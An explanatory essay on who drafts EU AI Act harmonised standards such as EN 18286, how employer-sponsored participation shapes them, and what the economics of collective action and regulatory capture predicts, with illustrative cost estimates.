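# Who ends up writing AI safety standards when participation is employer-sponsored

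## How AI standards are written and who pays the writers

A technical standard is a document in which interested parties agree on how to make, measure or manage something, such as the thread of a screw, the format of an email or the checks a manufacturer runs on a pacemaker. Most of the standards bodies that publish these documents are private organisations. Several have begun work on artificial intelligence since 2017, and in the European Union some of the resulting texts now carry legal weight under the AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The drafters are volunteers in that the standards body does not pay them, but someone else usually does, most often an employer with a stake in the text. Economists, telecoms researchers, courts and campaigners have asked whether this employer-sponsored participation determines whose interests prevail.

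### One clause on its way into law

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that place high-risk AI systems on the market, to test those systems by written procedures before and after release. A company that sells a program for ranking job applicants has this duty, for example, because the Act treats that use as high-risk. The testing procedures form one part of a quality management system, the set of procedures by which a firm controls its own work. The Act leaves it to a standard to specify how many tests to run, what kind, and what records to keep.

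The wording of a standard is worth fighting over because it affects both what the provider spends and how much protection a job applicant gets. BSI (2026), the British national standards body, compared Article 17 with two existing standards and concluded that neither corresponds to it. On the duty to verify and validate each AI system, ISO 9001, the general quality standard, has only generic steps for making a product. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, has requirements for the process, with controls that a company may select. A firm can have an excellent process on paper and still test a particular system badly.

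EN 18286, on quality management, is the European standard that now sets out the detail for Article 17. The European Commission, whose officials are publicly paid, started the process in May 2023, before the Act was final. It sent a standardisation request (a legal act asking for standards by a deadline) to CEN and CENELEC, the private European bodies for general and electrical standards. Slides in a Council of the EU document give the original deadline as April 2025. The Commission issued a new request in 2025 to match the finished law. CEN and CENELEC could have refused. Under the 2026 internal rules of CEN-CENELEC, that decision belongs to their Technical Boards, on which each national standards body has one permanent delegate. The Commission recorded their acceptance in the 2025 request.

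JTC 21, a joint committee the two bodies had set up in June 2021, was responsible for the drafting, and its Working Group 2 wrote the text. The Danish standards body runs the committee's secretariat. A working group consists of individual experts, who apply through a national standards body and are appointed by it. Formally, the experts serve "in a personal capacity", but under the same rules they should also be aware of national positions, so that the draft does not fail later. An engineer in the group may also be paid by a company that will have to follow the resulting standard.

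A convenor runs the group and judges whether it has reached consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important interested party, but not necessarily unanimity. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded group that speaks for small firms, holds the convenorship of Working Group 2, according to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. StandICT.eu, a programme through which the EU pays experts to do standards work, lists one of its own fellows as convenor in its *Artificial intelligence* entry for EN 18286. The consumer group ANEC also contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. This evidence doesn't show whose arguments prevailed, but it does count against the idea that the drafting group was open only to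 big technology firms.

An expert in a working group can delay a clause by objecting but cannot veto it. The group then refers the problem to its parent committee, JTC 21, whose members are countries. Each country sends one delegation, and its national body must ensure that the delegation takes account of all affected interests. The chair, who has no vote, must try for unanimity, then for consensus. If both fail, a majority of the national members can decide, with any sustained opposition recorded. A company that wants to stop a testing clause at this level has to persuade delegations, which will be easier if its staff sit in several of them.

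CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that, in response to delays, the Technical Boards asked JTC 21 in October 2025 to form a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Its members were to come from experts who were already active, which favours people who could afford to keep participating. The working groups would still see the texts for final comments. The delay also affected the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, cites the delayed standards in its recitals.

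iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* records that EN 18286 went out for enquiry, the stage of public comment and national voting, on 30 October 2025. At this stage the work moves to the mirror committees, the domestic groups that settle each country's position. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) names the German committee and shows public comment open until 20 April 2026, with the draft on sale from €149.80. Anyone may comment, but the national body casts the vote, and most of the people who turn comments into a national position are again taking part on an employer's time.

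Countries can reject the text at the national vote, where a clear negative result ends the matter. If the result is neither clear approval nor clear rejection, CEN's *Voting policy* (2024) provides for referral to the Technical Board, where a restricted class of national members decides by weighted vote if the delegates cannot agree. Ordinarily, the working group also helps resolve the enquiry comments and updates the draft before a second ballot, the Formal Vote. The October 2025 package allowed the boards to skip the Formal Vote if the enquiry went well, leaving JTC 21 to deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. This hurts outsiders who can speak only during the enquiry, because even an objection that succeeds comes too late to change the text that first takes legal effect.

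iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* entry records the close of voting on EN 18286, with formal approval, on 11 June 2026. National bodies must then adopt a European standard word for word and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it.

The last step before approval is the Commission's own assessment. Its staff had followed the drafting throughout. Seven officials were registered with JTC 21 as observers and counsellors, five of them from the unit that supervises the AI Act's implementation. They advise on the law but do not vote or draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the existing drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. For the final check the Commission relies on in-house experts and a checklist it agreed with CEN-CENELEC. The criteria apply directly to a testing clause, whose text must leave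 no room for arbitrary choices and whose tests must be reproducible. If a standard fails, the Commission can withhold approval and consider writing its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act. It is not allowed to rewrite technical content that satisfies the law. Even after approval, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection.

EN 18286 passed, and the European Commission cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette of laws, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and was the first AI Act standard to reach that stage.

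### What citation in the Official Journal does

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), published in July, already described EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. A harmonised standard is one that the standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The legal effect began only in October. Once the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, anyone who follows it has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts a product's compliance must show that the product breaks the law.

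The standard is voluntary. A provider may prove by other means that its testing satisfies Article 17, but it then carries the burden of proof itself, so most firms will probably follow the standard because it is safer. For most practical purposes, the committee's wording then becomes the legal requirement, so the choice of who drafts it has legal as well as technical consequences.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), which began as an Irish dispute over building stone, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a harmonised standard whose reference is published in the Official Journal forms part of EU law, so the Court may interpret it. The Court also cited the Commission's duty of "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work. In 2024 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, won access to harmonised standards that the Commission had refused to release. Euronews (2024)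 reported that the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure and overturned a 2021 ruling in the Commission's favour.

Neither judgment opened the drafting process to the public. JTC 21 shares its minutes and participant lists only with participants, as the European Ombudsman noted when opening the inquiry in September 2025. The inquiry followed a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The complaint asked for experts' affiliations, consultants' clients and committee minutes. The Commission answered that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, so the 2024 ruling cannot cover drafts or minutes, and that releasing preparatory papers would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, replied in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness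 and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position on such documents.

The European Ombudsman issued her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and credited the Commission with a meaningful review of the finished standards, but urged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. The Commission's reading of the case law is defensible, though it lets the public read the standards without finding out who wrote them.

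### Individuals, companies and countries

Standards bodies differ in who counts as a member. Membership rules determine whose name is on a vote or a proposal, and so what a researcher can count.

| Body | What it writes | Who the members are | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 (joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC) | International AI standards | National standards bodies | Consensus, then national votes |
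| JTC 21 (joint committee of CEN and CENELEC) | European AI standards, including those for the AI Act | National standards bodies, one delegation per country | Consensus, then national votes |
| IEEE (a professional association of engineers) | Standards across electronics and computing, some on AI ethics | Individuals in some projects, companies and other organisations in the rest | One vote per person or per organisation |
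| IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force) | Many of the internet's core standards | No formal members; anyone takes part as an individual | Chairs judge "rough consensus" without a vote |
| 3GPP (a partnership of regional standards bodies) | Mobile network standards | Mainly companies, which join through a regional body | Consensus, with a vote in reserve |

JTC 21 adopts SC 42's international standards where they suit European needs and otherwise writes its own. ANSI, the American national body, holds SC 42's secretariat, according to ISO. Outside organisations can follow the work through formal liaisons, including Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and MedTech Europe, a trade association. Liaison organisations can see documents and contribute, but they have no national vote.

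IETF and 3GPP write few rules about AI safety, but they are relevant here because they keep large public archives of proposals, with names and usually employers attached. Researchers have been able to follow texts there, which they can't do at JTC 21 because of its confidentiality.

The membership column is not a reliable guide to who pays. An IETF participant speaks as an individual, though a company may well have paid for the trip. Members of a national delegation speak for their country but may work for a multinational with staff in three other delegations. Only in a body like 3GPP, where the company itself is the member, does a participant's formal role make clear who is paying.

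### What "volunteer" means

CEN-CENELEC, ISO and other standards bodies generally do not pay the experts who draft for them. The expert's employer or client bears the cost, most of which is working time spent on meetings, preparatory reading, written comments and calls over a project that may last years. Other costs include travel, documents, and membership fees where a national body or consortium charges them. Self-employed experts contribute their time unpaid.

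Public money funds some participation. The EU gives grants to four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment in European standards work, known as Annex III organisations after the annex that sets out their criteria. StandICT.eu supports individual experts. The Commission concedes in its reply to the Ombudsman that the length of the work and the cost of taking part are still among these groups' main difficulties.

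The same reply contains the standard defence of industry participation, which has some merit. Turning a legal duty into a test that a laboratory can repeat requires people who have built and tested AI systems, and most of them work in industry. Companies are also the main users of the resulting standards. A committee without these experts might well produce a clause that nobody can apply. But the defence does not address what the experts do when the clause that is best for the public is also expensive for their employer.

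### What lies outside the committees

The Commission has asked for harmonised standards in ten areas, all for high-risk systems: risk management, dataset quality, record keeping, transparency towards users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking that a system meets the rules).

Large general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, are instead covered by a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. The Code relies on documents that each company writes for itself. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), for example, a provider must allocate four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and describe the allocation in its own Safety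 and Security Framework. Much of what people in AI safety worry about most, such as when a model is too dangerous to release or how to contain it during tests, therefore depends on the Code and these company frameworks. The employer's influence on the frameworks is open, because the company itself is the author.

### Participation, influence and capture

People arguing about standards often conflate three claims: that companies fill the committee seats, that they change the text, and that the changes harm the public. Each claim needs its own evidence, but it is easy to prove one and assert the others without support.

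Participation means having a seat, attending, submitting comments, or holding a post such as convenor or editor. Rosters, attendance sheets and comment files are evidence of it if they show affiliations and, ideally, who pays. In JTC 21 they mostly do not. The online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, and the code of conduct forbids participants to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent when they use what they have heard. Counts therefore depend on surveys and on what experts disclose about themselves, and a consultant may appear as independent even when a client is paying for their participation.

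Influence means a change in the adopted text that would not have happened without a given participant. Suppose a draft says that a provider "shall" test each system before release, and the final version says "should". In standards language, that turns a requirement into a recommendation. If a company proposed the new word, the comment file shows that the proposal succeeded, but not that the company caused the change. Five national bodies may have wanted the same thing, or the company may have backed a change that was coming anyway. Better evidence comes from comparing similar proposals from different sponsors, or from looking at what happens when a participant arrives or leaves for reasons unrelated to the text. Interviews help explain how a change happened, though people both overestimate and underestimate their own importance. Influence can also keep a clause out of the draft entirely,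 which leaves much less evidence.

Capture is a stronger charge than influence, because it means that influence steadily shifts a rule away from the public interest and towards the interests of those it regulates. One softened verb cannot establish capture, since the change might be an honest correction. For instance, a vendor's engineer might point out that nobody could reproduce the test as written, in which case the vendor has influenced the text and the public is better off. Showing capture requires a pattern of many decisions that shift in the same direction, and a measure of the public interest that does not depend on who won.

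The AI Act supplies part of such a yardstick, since a draft can fall short of the article it is meant to serve. The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and overall aim differ from the Act's. But the standard dates from 2023, before the Act was final, and its drafters were writing for another purpose, so these differences are not evidence that anyone distorted it. A gap between a standard and the Act also would not prove harm without evidence of what happened to the people a weaker clause left exposed, and nobody can have that evidence yet for a standard that took effect in October 2026.

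## Economic theory: why those who pay to attend may prevail

### The decision to attend

A company deciding whether to send an engineer to a drafting group can compare what the seat costs with what it might change. Attending pays if

change in the chance of winning × stake > cost of the seat

where the stake is what the company gains if the committee adopts its preferred wording.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the vendor of a program that ranks job applicants would gain €50 million if the committee dropped a testing clause. A seat costs €100,000 over the life of the project and raises the odds of dropping the clause by one percentage point. That makes the seat worth €500,000 to the vendor, five times its cost. Without the clause, a million applicants would lose €100 each, because the program wrongly rejects some of them. Their total loss would be €100 million, twice the vendor's gain,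 so on these figures the clause should stay. A seat on the applicants' side would shift the odds back by a point, but that is worth only €1 to each applicant, so none of them would pay €100,000 for it.

The applicants could pool their money. One point is worth €1 million to them as a group, so ten cents each would pay for the seat and return ten times the outlay. But the clause, if it survives, protects everyone whether or not they paid, so each applicant does best by letting the others pay. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson generalized this argument, holding that a large group with a common interest will not act on it unless its members are compelled to contribute or get some private benefit from doing so. A small group may act without either condition, because one member's share of the gain may justify paying the whole cost.

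Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, applied similar reasoning to the state and concluded that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits from it. Outsiders don't oppose a policy that costs each of them very little, because even learning about it would cost them more than the policy does. The same holds for standards. The German draft of EN 18286 sold for at least €149.80, more than the €100 that each applicant in the example stands to lose.

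The calculation doesn't always favour industry over the public. At the prices above, the break-even stake is €10 million. If a hundred small vendors shared the €50 million equally, one point would be worth €5,000 to each, and none of them would attend either. Stigler similarly conjectured that more concentrated industries can put more money into a campaign for legislation. He also expected compact groups of customers to fight back, and looked for this in American states' licensing of occupations. Veterinarians were the one occupation in his sample with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and licensing came later in states with a lot of livestock relative to their rural population. But more than half of the coefficients in his comparison of states were insignificant, and he said himself that the results were not robust.

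Sociologists have also disputed the claim that large groups fail. Oliver, in *Paradox of Group Size*, pointed to empirical findings against it and explained them by noting that a larger group has more resources and more potential contributors. A million applicants may include a few who care enough to found an association, which a foundation or a government may then fund. The calculation therefore explains why scattered people rarely attend on their own behalf, but not how many organisations will attend for them.

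The one-point shift is the least certain number in the example, because nobody knows it in advance and it depends on who else attends. The cost is also hard to assign to a single clause, since one seat gives access to the whole document and what the engineer learns may help with the next one. A company with an interest in twenty clauses can spread the cost over all of them.

### Waiting for the other side to give way

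When a committee works by consensus and each side can hold up agreement, whose wording it adopts may depend on who is prepared to hold out, not just on who attends. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination Through Committees and Markets*, compared a committee with a market in which one firm commits to a technology and hopes that others follow. They found the committee slower but more likely to end in agreement, and better on balance even after allowing for the value of speed.

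Their committee is a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides pay to keep going and the first to quit loses. Suppose two firms back rival designs. A firm earns W if the committee adopts its own design and a smaller sum, L, if it adopts the other. Both firms prefer either design to having no standard. Each month of deadlock costs each firm c, including staff time and delayed profit.

Neither firm can plan to quit on a known date, because its rival would wait until then and the firm would have done better to quit on the first day. In the symmetric solution, each firm therefore quits at random, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between quitting and holding on. Levin (2004) derives this rate in the teaching notes *Wars of Attrition*. Holding on for a month costs c and brings a gain of W − L if the rival quits. The two balance when the rival's chance of quitting is c/(W − L) per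 month. Since either firm may quit, the deadlock ends at twice that rate, and the expected delay is (W − L)/2c months.

Let W be €60 million, L €36 million and c €1 million a month. Each firm then quits at a rate of one in 24 per month, and the average deadlock lasts 12 months. Over those 12 months each firm spends €12 million for an even chance of an extra €24 million, and that chance is also worth €12 million. On average each firm ends up with €36 million, the same as if it had conceded on the first day. Settling by coin toss at the start would have given each firm an average of €48 million.

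In the basic model, the firm with the lower cost of waiting can be the less likely to win. Suppose the prize W − L is €10 million for both firms, but a month of deadlock costs firm A €1 million and firm B €2 million. Because B's costs are higher, it will stay only if A is more likely to quit. A therefore has to quit at a rate of 20 per cent a month, while B quits at 10 per cent, so A wins only one time in three. Levin gets the same odd result by varying the prize instead: a firm that values winning at 5 beats one that values it at 10 two times in three. The model also has solutions in which one side quits at once and the other never does, but it does not determine which side quits.

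The intuitive answer returns if we assume a slight chance that either side will never quit, perhaps because it gains from the deadlock. If that chance is one in a hundred for each side, Levin's formula gives a 90 per cent probability that B, for which waiting is expensive, gives way at the outset. *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (Myatt, 2005) extends this to the case where each side's valuation is private. As the chance that a side will never quit becomes very small, the side that others expect to be weaker almost always quits immediately, even if it values winning more.

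If Myatt is right, a reputation for staying power may matter more than a strong argument. A company with a permanent standards department looks as if it can wait for years, whereas a charity on a two-year grant does not. The charity might therefore drop an objection without pressing it, and the file would show no conflict. A participant who never quits is also more realistic in AI standards than in the textbook, because a company that expects a missing standard to postpone its legal duties gains from every month of delay. The model doesn't fit perfectly, though, because JTC 21 can fall back on a vote.

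### When waiting reveals quality

So far we have assumed that the two designs are equally good. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, let them differ in quality, and only the firm behind a design knows how good it is. The winner and the loser now each receive a share of the value that the adopted design creates. If the winner gets 30 per cent and the loser 20 per cent, a firm would rather concede than win against a design that it knew to be more than one and a half times as good as its own.

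In this version, winning is worth more to a firm with a good design, so that firm holds out longer, and in the symmetric solution the better design wins. Farrell and Simcoe measure vested interest as (W − L)/L, the winner's advantage relative to the loser's share, which is 0.5 here. The delay grows with vested interest. When vested interest is very large, the loss from waiting can exceed the benefit of getting the better design, and a neutral participant who breaks the tie can improve the outcome even without being able to judge the designs.

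The best argument for leaving standards to interested firms is that a contest between them can reveal what each knows. This assumes that one firm waits longer than another only because of the quality of its proposal. Farrell and Simcoe concede that this may be optimistic, because small firms are often more eager than large ones to have any standard at all, so the process may favour the large firms' proposals. Simcoe later developed a related bargaining model and tested it on IETF records. The 2009 paper also predicts that the firms with the strongest vested interests will be the ones that take part, by the same reasoning as the attendance calculation.

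### What could hold sponsors back

Competition between firms is the most obvious check. If one vendor proposes a test that only its own product can pass, its rivals have the money and knowledge to object. Business customers may object too. A bank that buys hiring software may face claims from rejected applicants, and under the figures above, it will pay for a seat if its stake exceeds €10 million.

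A voluntary standard also has to attract users. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) studies sponsors who choose among more or less independent certifiers, including standards bodies, to persuade users. *Governing the Anti-commons* (Simcoe, 2013) describes the trade-off between a friendly body, which is likely to endorse the sponsor's technology, and a body with more legitimacy, which has greater influence on the firms deciding whether to build that technology into their products. A sponsor that packs a committee may win the vote but find that nobody adopts the standard.

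Some evidence supports this. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole found in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* that standards bodies oriented towards technology sponsors ask those sponsors for fewer concessions. These bodies also tended to have better standards, which fits the model because a strong technology has less need for a demanding body's endorsement.

The check works only to the extent that the people who adopt a standard are also the people it affects. Providers of AI systems, not the job applicants those systems affect, decide whether to adopt EN 18286. The presumption of conformity gives providers a reason to use the standard even if it protects applicants poorly. Sponsors also have limited room for forum shopping, because the Commission addressed its request to CEN and CENELEC, and a standard from a friendlier consortium would not have the same legal effect. The Commission's assessment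 before citation has to provide part of the scrutiny that sceptical adopters provide elsewhere.

The knowledge that firms bring is harder to assess. A vendor's engineer who says that a proposed test costs €2 million and misses most faults may be right or exaggerating, and someone who has never run the test can't easily tell. A rival's engineer could, and would have a reason to speak up if the rival wanted the standard to require the test. So the value of industry expertise to everyone else depends partly on whether the experts' employers disagree.

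### Compatibility standards and safety standards

Most of this theory concerns compatibility standards, which let products from different makers work together. Firms setting these standards compete to have their own technology adopted, so each has a reason to expose flaws in its rivals' proposals. Users are mostly absent from the process, but they tend to gain when the better design is chosen.

A safety standard can also set the firms writing it against the people it is meant to protect. Suppose two vendors of hiring software would each save €25 million if the testing clause were deleted, and neither cares who proposes the deletion. In the formula, W equals L and the expected delay is zero, so the vendors agree at once. This is the ideal case in Farrell and Simcoe's model, which measures performance by what the participants receive. Farrell and Simcoe assume that users' interests are broadly,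 though imperfectly, in line with those of the participating firms. Here the interests conflict, because the vendors save money by dropping tests that would have protected applicants. Quick consensus may therefore mean either that the experts found the right answer or that nobody present had a reason to object.

Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that firms can unite more easily behind lighter rules, which lower costs for all of them, than behind barriers to entry, which hurt some of them. That gives a reason to expect such alliances. Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive capture" when organised firms make regulation weaker than the law intended or the public interest requires. They write about public regulation, mostly American, and none of the economists above was writing about AI, so applying these arguments to AI committees is an inference.

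The contrast between the two kinds of standard is not absolute, because firms that fight over a compatibility standard can still share an interest in charging users more. Farrell and Simcoe give the example of the codes that determine whether a mobile phone can use a given network. The carriers helped write the standard, and they could make switching costlier for customers by locking the codes.

Safety standards can divide an industry, too. A vendor that already tests thoroughly may welcome a clause that forces its rivals to spend the same money, and a testing laboratory earns more from a demanding clause. Large firms may favour expensive rules in general. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises Sam Peltzman's point that large, established companies can bear the cost of proving new drugs safe and effective much more easily than small innovators can. Peltzman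 also links the Dodd-Frank reforms, introduced in the United States in 2010 to make banks safer, to the exit of many smaller banks. Big AI companies might therefore defend a costly clause, which might protect the public but reduce competition.

These accounts lead to different expectations about what researchers should find in attendance lists and drafts.

| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
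|---|---|---|
| Collective action (Olson, Stigler) | Parties with large individual stakes attend; scattered users do not, unless someone funds them | Unfunded users attend in numbers |
| War of attrition (Farrell and Saloner, Farrell and Simcoe) | Delay grows with the gap between winning and losing | Committees settle high-stakes disputes as fast as minor ones |
| Need for adopters (Lerner and Tirole) | Sponsors concede more when users are hard to persuade | Concessions have no relation to what users will accept |
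| Shared interest in a cheap rule | Competing firms make similar comments, and costly duties weaken with little open conflict among them | Firms split over strictness, or costly duties survive without outside support |
| Costly rules as a barrier to entry (Stigler, Peltzman) | Large firms defend expensive duties and small firms oppose them | Large firms oppose duties that would hurt small rivals more |

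The last two accounts predict opposite changes to the text, so anyone who chooses between them afterwards can explain any outcome as a victory for industry. A useful test must specify in advance which firms gain from which wording.

### Proving capture

Carpenter and Moss set out to stop this kind of loose inference. They count a steady shift towards an industry's interest as capture only if the industry's own intent and action brought it about. Anyone alleging it should do three things:

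- State what the public interest requires, in terms specific enough that evidence or argument could show the statement to be wrong.
- Show that the policy moved away from that and towards the industry's interest.
- Show that the industry acted with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

The attendance calculation supplies none of these. It shows only that the vendor has a motive, which Carpenter and Moss hold proves nothing by itself. Showing that the vendor gained is not enough either. Carpenter and Moss object to Stigler's argument that researchers should infer a regulation's true purpose from its effects, because almost any rule benefits someone, so a search for winners will always succeed. Engstrom (2013) likewise warns that any argument about capture depends on a difficult judgment about what would have happened otherwise.

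Article 17 could serve as the benchmark for the testing clause, and successive drafts could show how the clause changed. Checking the third condition requires the comments that companies filed and some record of what they were trying to achieve. Intent will usually be the hardest to establish, because a company that wants to save money and one that honestly thinks a test is useless may file the same comment.

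Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak from strong capture. Under weak capture the public still gains from the rule, though less than it should, while under strong capture it would be better off with no rule or a complete replacement. In the example, the full clause costs the vendor €50 million and spares applicants €100 million, a net gain of €50 million. A diluted clause that costs €20 million and spares them €60 million still yields a net gain of €40 million, which would be weak capture if the other conditions held. A clause that costs €20 million and spares them only €10 million would be strong capture, because it leaves society €10 million worse off.

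A harmonised standard complicates this comparison because the AI Act's duties would bind providers even without EN 18286. A weak standard could therefore leave applicants worse off than no standard, even if every clause required something useful, because it would shift the burden of proof to the authority challenging a provider.

The full test may be too strict for most real cases. The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" and notes that Carpenter and Moss themselves doubt that any case meets it without controversy. Their closest candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market. Even after congressional hearings and decades of scholarship on the Board, they found the industry's intent and action hard to establish.

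## Surveys, interviews and cost accounts: what taking part costs and whom participants speak for

The attendance calculation used an invented price for a seat. Real prices are hard to find. Standards bodies publish their fees, but an estimate has to start from the hours engineers spend on drafts, and employers rarely publish those.

### The price of a seat

*Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, reports one participant's estimate of the time each standard takes. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who works in JTC 21 for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), puts it at two to ten hours a month, spent on meetings, reading and comments. The load is lightest at the start and closest to ten hours when the group negotiates over the comments on a draft.

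The table's example is an expert who follows five standards and spends six hours a month on each. Six hours is the midpoint of his range, and everything else in the table is an assumption.

| Item | Basis | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 5 standards × 6 hours × 12 months = 360 hours, at €100 an hour | €36,000 |
| Travel | Three trips at €1,500 | €4,500 |
| National body and meeting fees | Lump sum | €1,000 |
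| Total | | €41,500 |

The total falls to €17,500 at two hours a month per standard and rises to €65,500 at ten. The hourly rate matters as much. A union researcher at €50 an hour would cost €23,500 a year, while a senior AI engineer whose time the employer values at €300 an hour would cost €113,500. Staff time makes up 87 per cent of the middle estimate, so abolishing every fee and moving every meeting online would save only 13 per cent.

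Saint-Aubin and David Filip, who works for Huawei and takes part in JTC 21, told Galvagna that a standard takes two to five years, and closer to five in a new area like AI. Over five years, the seat priced in the table would cost €207,500, about twice the figure in the attendance calculation, though that sum covers five standards.

A multinational would pay €166,000 a year for four such experts whether they sat in four national delegations or one, but in a single delegation they could influence only one national position. A coordinated team would probably cost less than four separate seats, since one specialist at headquarters can prepare the comments for all four experts.

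Other bodies tie money to votes in different ways. Jakobs (2011), in *How People and Stakeholders Shape Standards*, describes the IEEE 802.11 committee, which is behind wifi and where votes belong to individuals. A newcomer had to attend three out of four consecutive plenary meetings to get a vote, and then keep attending and voting to keep it, so somebody had to pay for the trips. ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, had membership levels that in Jakobs's view basically let companies buy voting power.

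### Accounts for the whole of Europe

Estimates for the entire European system give a rough check on the table. BusinessEurope (2024), the employers' federation, cites a 2021 study for the European Commission in which the consultancy EY counted more than 155,000 experts in the work of the European standards bodies and valued their work at €2.5 billion. If that is a yearly figure, it comes to about €16,000 per expert, or 160 hours at €100 an hour. This is close to the low estimate above, which would make sense if most experts follow only one or two standards.

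The standards bodies' own estimate is far lower. The European Commission's *Standardisation* page quotes them as saying that industry experts spend a little over €900 million a year, a figure that covers international and national work as well as European. The estimates differ by a factor of nearly three, so they indicate little more than the order of magnitude.

The same 2021 study put the cost of developing one European standard at between €780,000 and €1 million. If the full €1 million went on staff time at €100 an hour, it would pay for 10,000 hours, enough for about 28 people to work ten hours a month for three years. An older Commission impact assessment, quoted by BusinessEurope, estimated that a compulsory two-year deadline could add €150,000 to €200,000, nearly all of it paid by industry.

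BusinessEurope uses these figures to argue that industry pays for the system while others benefit without contributing. The argument is at least partly right. According to the 2021 study, the largest productivity gains go to sectors that buy from those applying the standards, and many of the firms that benefit never sent anyone to a meeting. But BusinessEurope's claim that "more than 99 EUR" of every €100 comes from outside the EU budget is easy to misread as industry's share. The 99 euros come from "private/public actors", so they include public money from other sources. The impact assessment put industry's share at 93 to 95 per cent. Paying for a standard also doesn't show that the payer's wording is good for anyone else.

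### Public money for other seats

The European Commission gave the Ombudsman average yearly figures for its grants to the four Annex III organisations. The grants cover all of the organisations' European standards work, of which AI is a small part. The third column shows each grant divided by the €41,500 estimated above.

| Organisation | Average EU grant per year | Seats it could buy | Part in JTC 21, according to the Commission |
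|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC (consumers) | €1.37 million | 33 | Experts in all working groups |
| ECOS (environment) | €833,000 | 20 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC (workers) | €366,000 | 9 | Active in several working groups; leads the group on inclusiveness |
| Small Business Standards (small firms) | €1.65 million | 40 | Holds the convenorship of Working Group 2 |

The seat numbers are upper limits, because the money also pays for policy work, publicity, coordination with national members and the reports that the EU requires of grant holders. The four grants total €4.2 million, which is 0.17 per cent of the €2.5 billion at which EY valued the experts, or about 0.5 per cent of the lower estimate for industry alone. The multinational's four seats in a single AI committee would cost 45 per cent of the total ETUC receives.

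Still, the size of a group's grant doesn't reliably indicate how much it works on AI. ETUC gets less than half as much as ECOS but is much more active in JTC 21. An organisation with a fixed budget has to choose among hundreds of drafts, and ECOS, the environmental group, has evidently put its effort elsewhere.

These experts have a sponsor as well. ANEC (2025) says that it has no alternative to EU funding and therefore has to accept the growing paperwork. The European Commission, which funds it, also requests the standards and later judges them. The Commission does not sell hiring software, so the conflict of interest is milder than a vendor's, but a group it funds might still hesitate to criticize its policy. ANEC's Chiara Giovannini did criticize it, telling Galvagna that policymakers should either fund civil society properly or stop carrying out public policy through standards.

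In June 2025 the European Commission published an evaluation of Regulation 1025/2012, which governs its dealings with the standards bodies and provides for these grants. The *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) calls the regulation "moderately effective" at bringing in small firms and civil society. It adds that many consider these groups' real impact limited, and that the groups often lack the resources, capacity and skills for such long, complicated work. A harmonised standard took six years on average from start to finish, three of them for drafting and reaching consensus.

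The evaluation is less helpful on costs. It describes the cost of expert participation as "significant" but acknowledges that solid data are lacking on what the system costs companies and civil society groups. It pieces together industry's costs from consultations, surveys and interviews. The Commission told the Ombudsman that, according to the full evaluation, EU funding offsets most of the Annex III organisations' costs. That may well be true of the four groups that receive grants, but it doesn't show how many others stayed away because they had no grant. The Commission is now preparing to revise the law, and Intellera Consulting and Fraunhofer ISI's *Review of the EU Standardisation Regulation* (2026), a questionnaire for companies, was still collecting views on the options in April 2026.

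### Getting in and being heard

Galvagna studied groups without a grant as well as those with one. She drew on seven interviews from the spring of 2022, a workshop that June and a review of documents. The interviewees included people from Huawei and the accounting firm Ernst & Young as well as from ETUC and ANEC. Twenty-five people attended the workshop, and fewer than half of them answered the polls. Galvagna had some stake in the subject, having taken part in an ETUC task force on AI and once applied unsuccessfully for a student-led non-profit to join CEN-CENELEC's work as a liaison organisation. She discloses both facts and calls her conclusions tentative.

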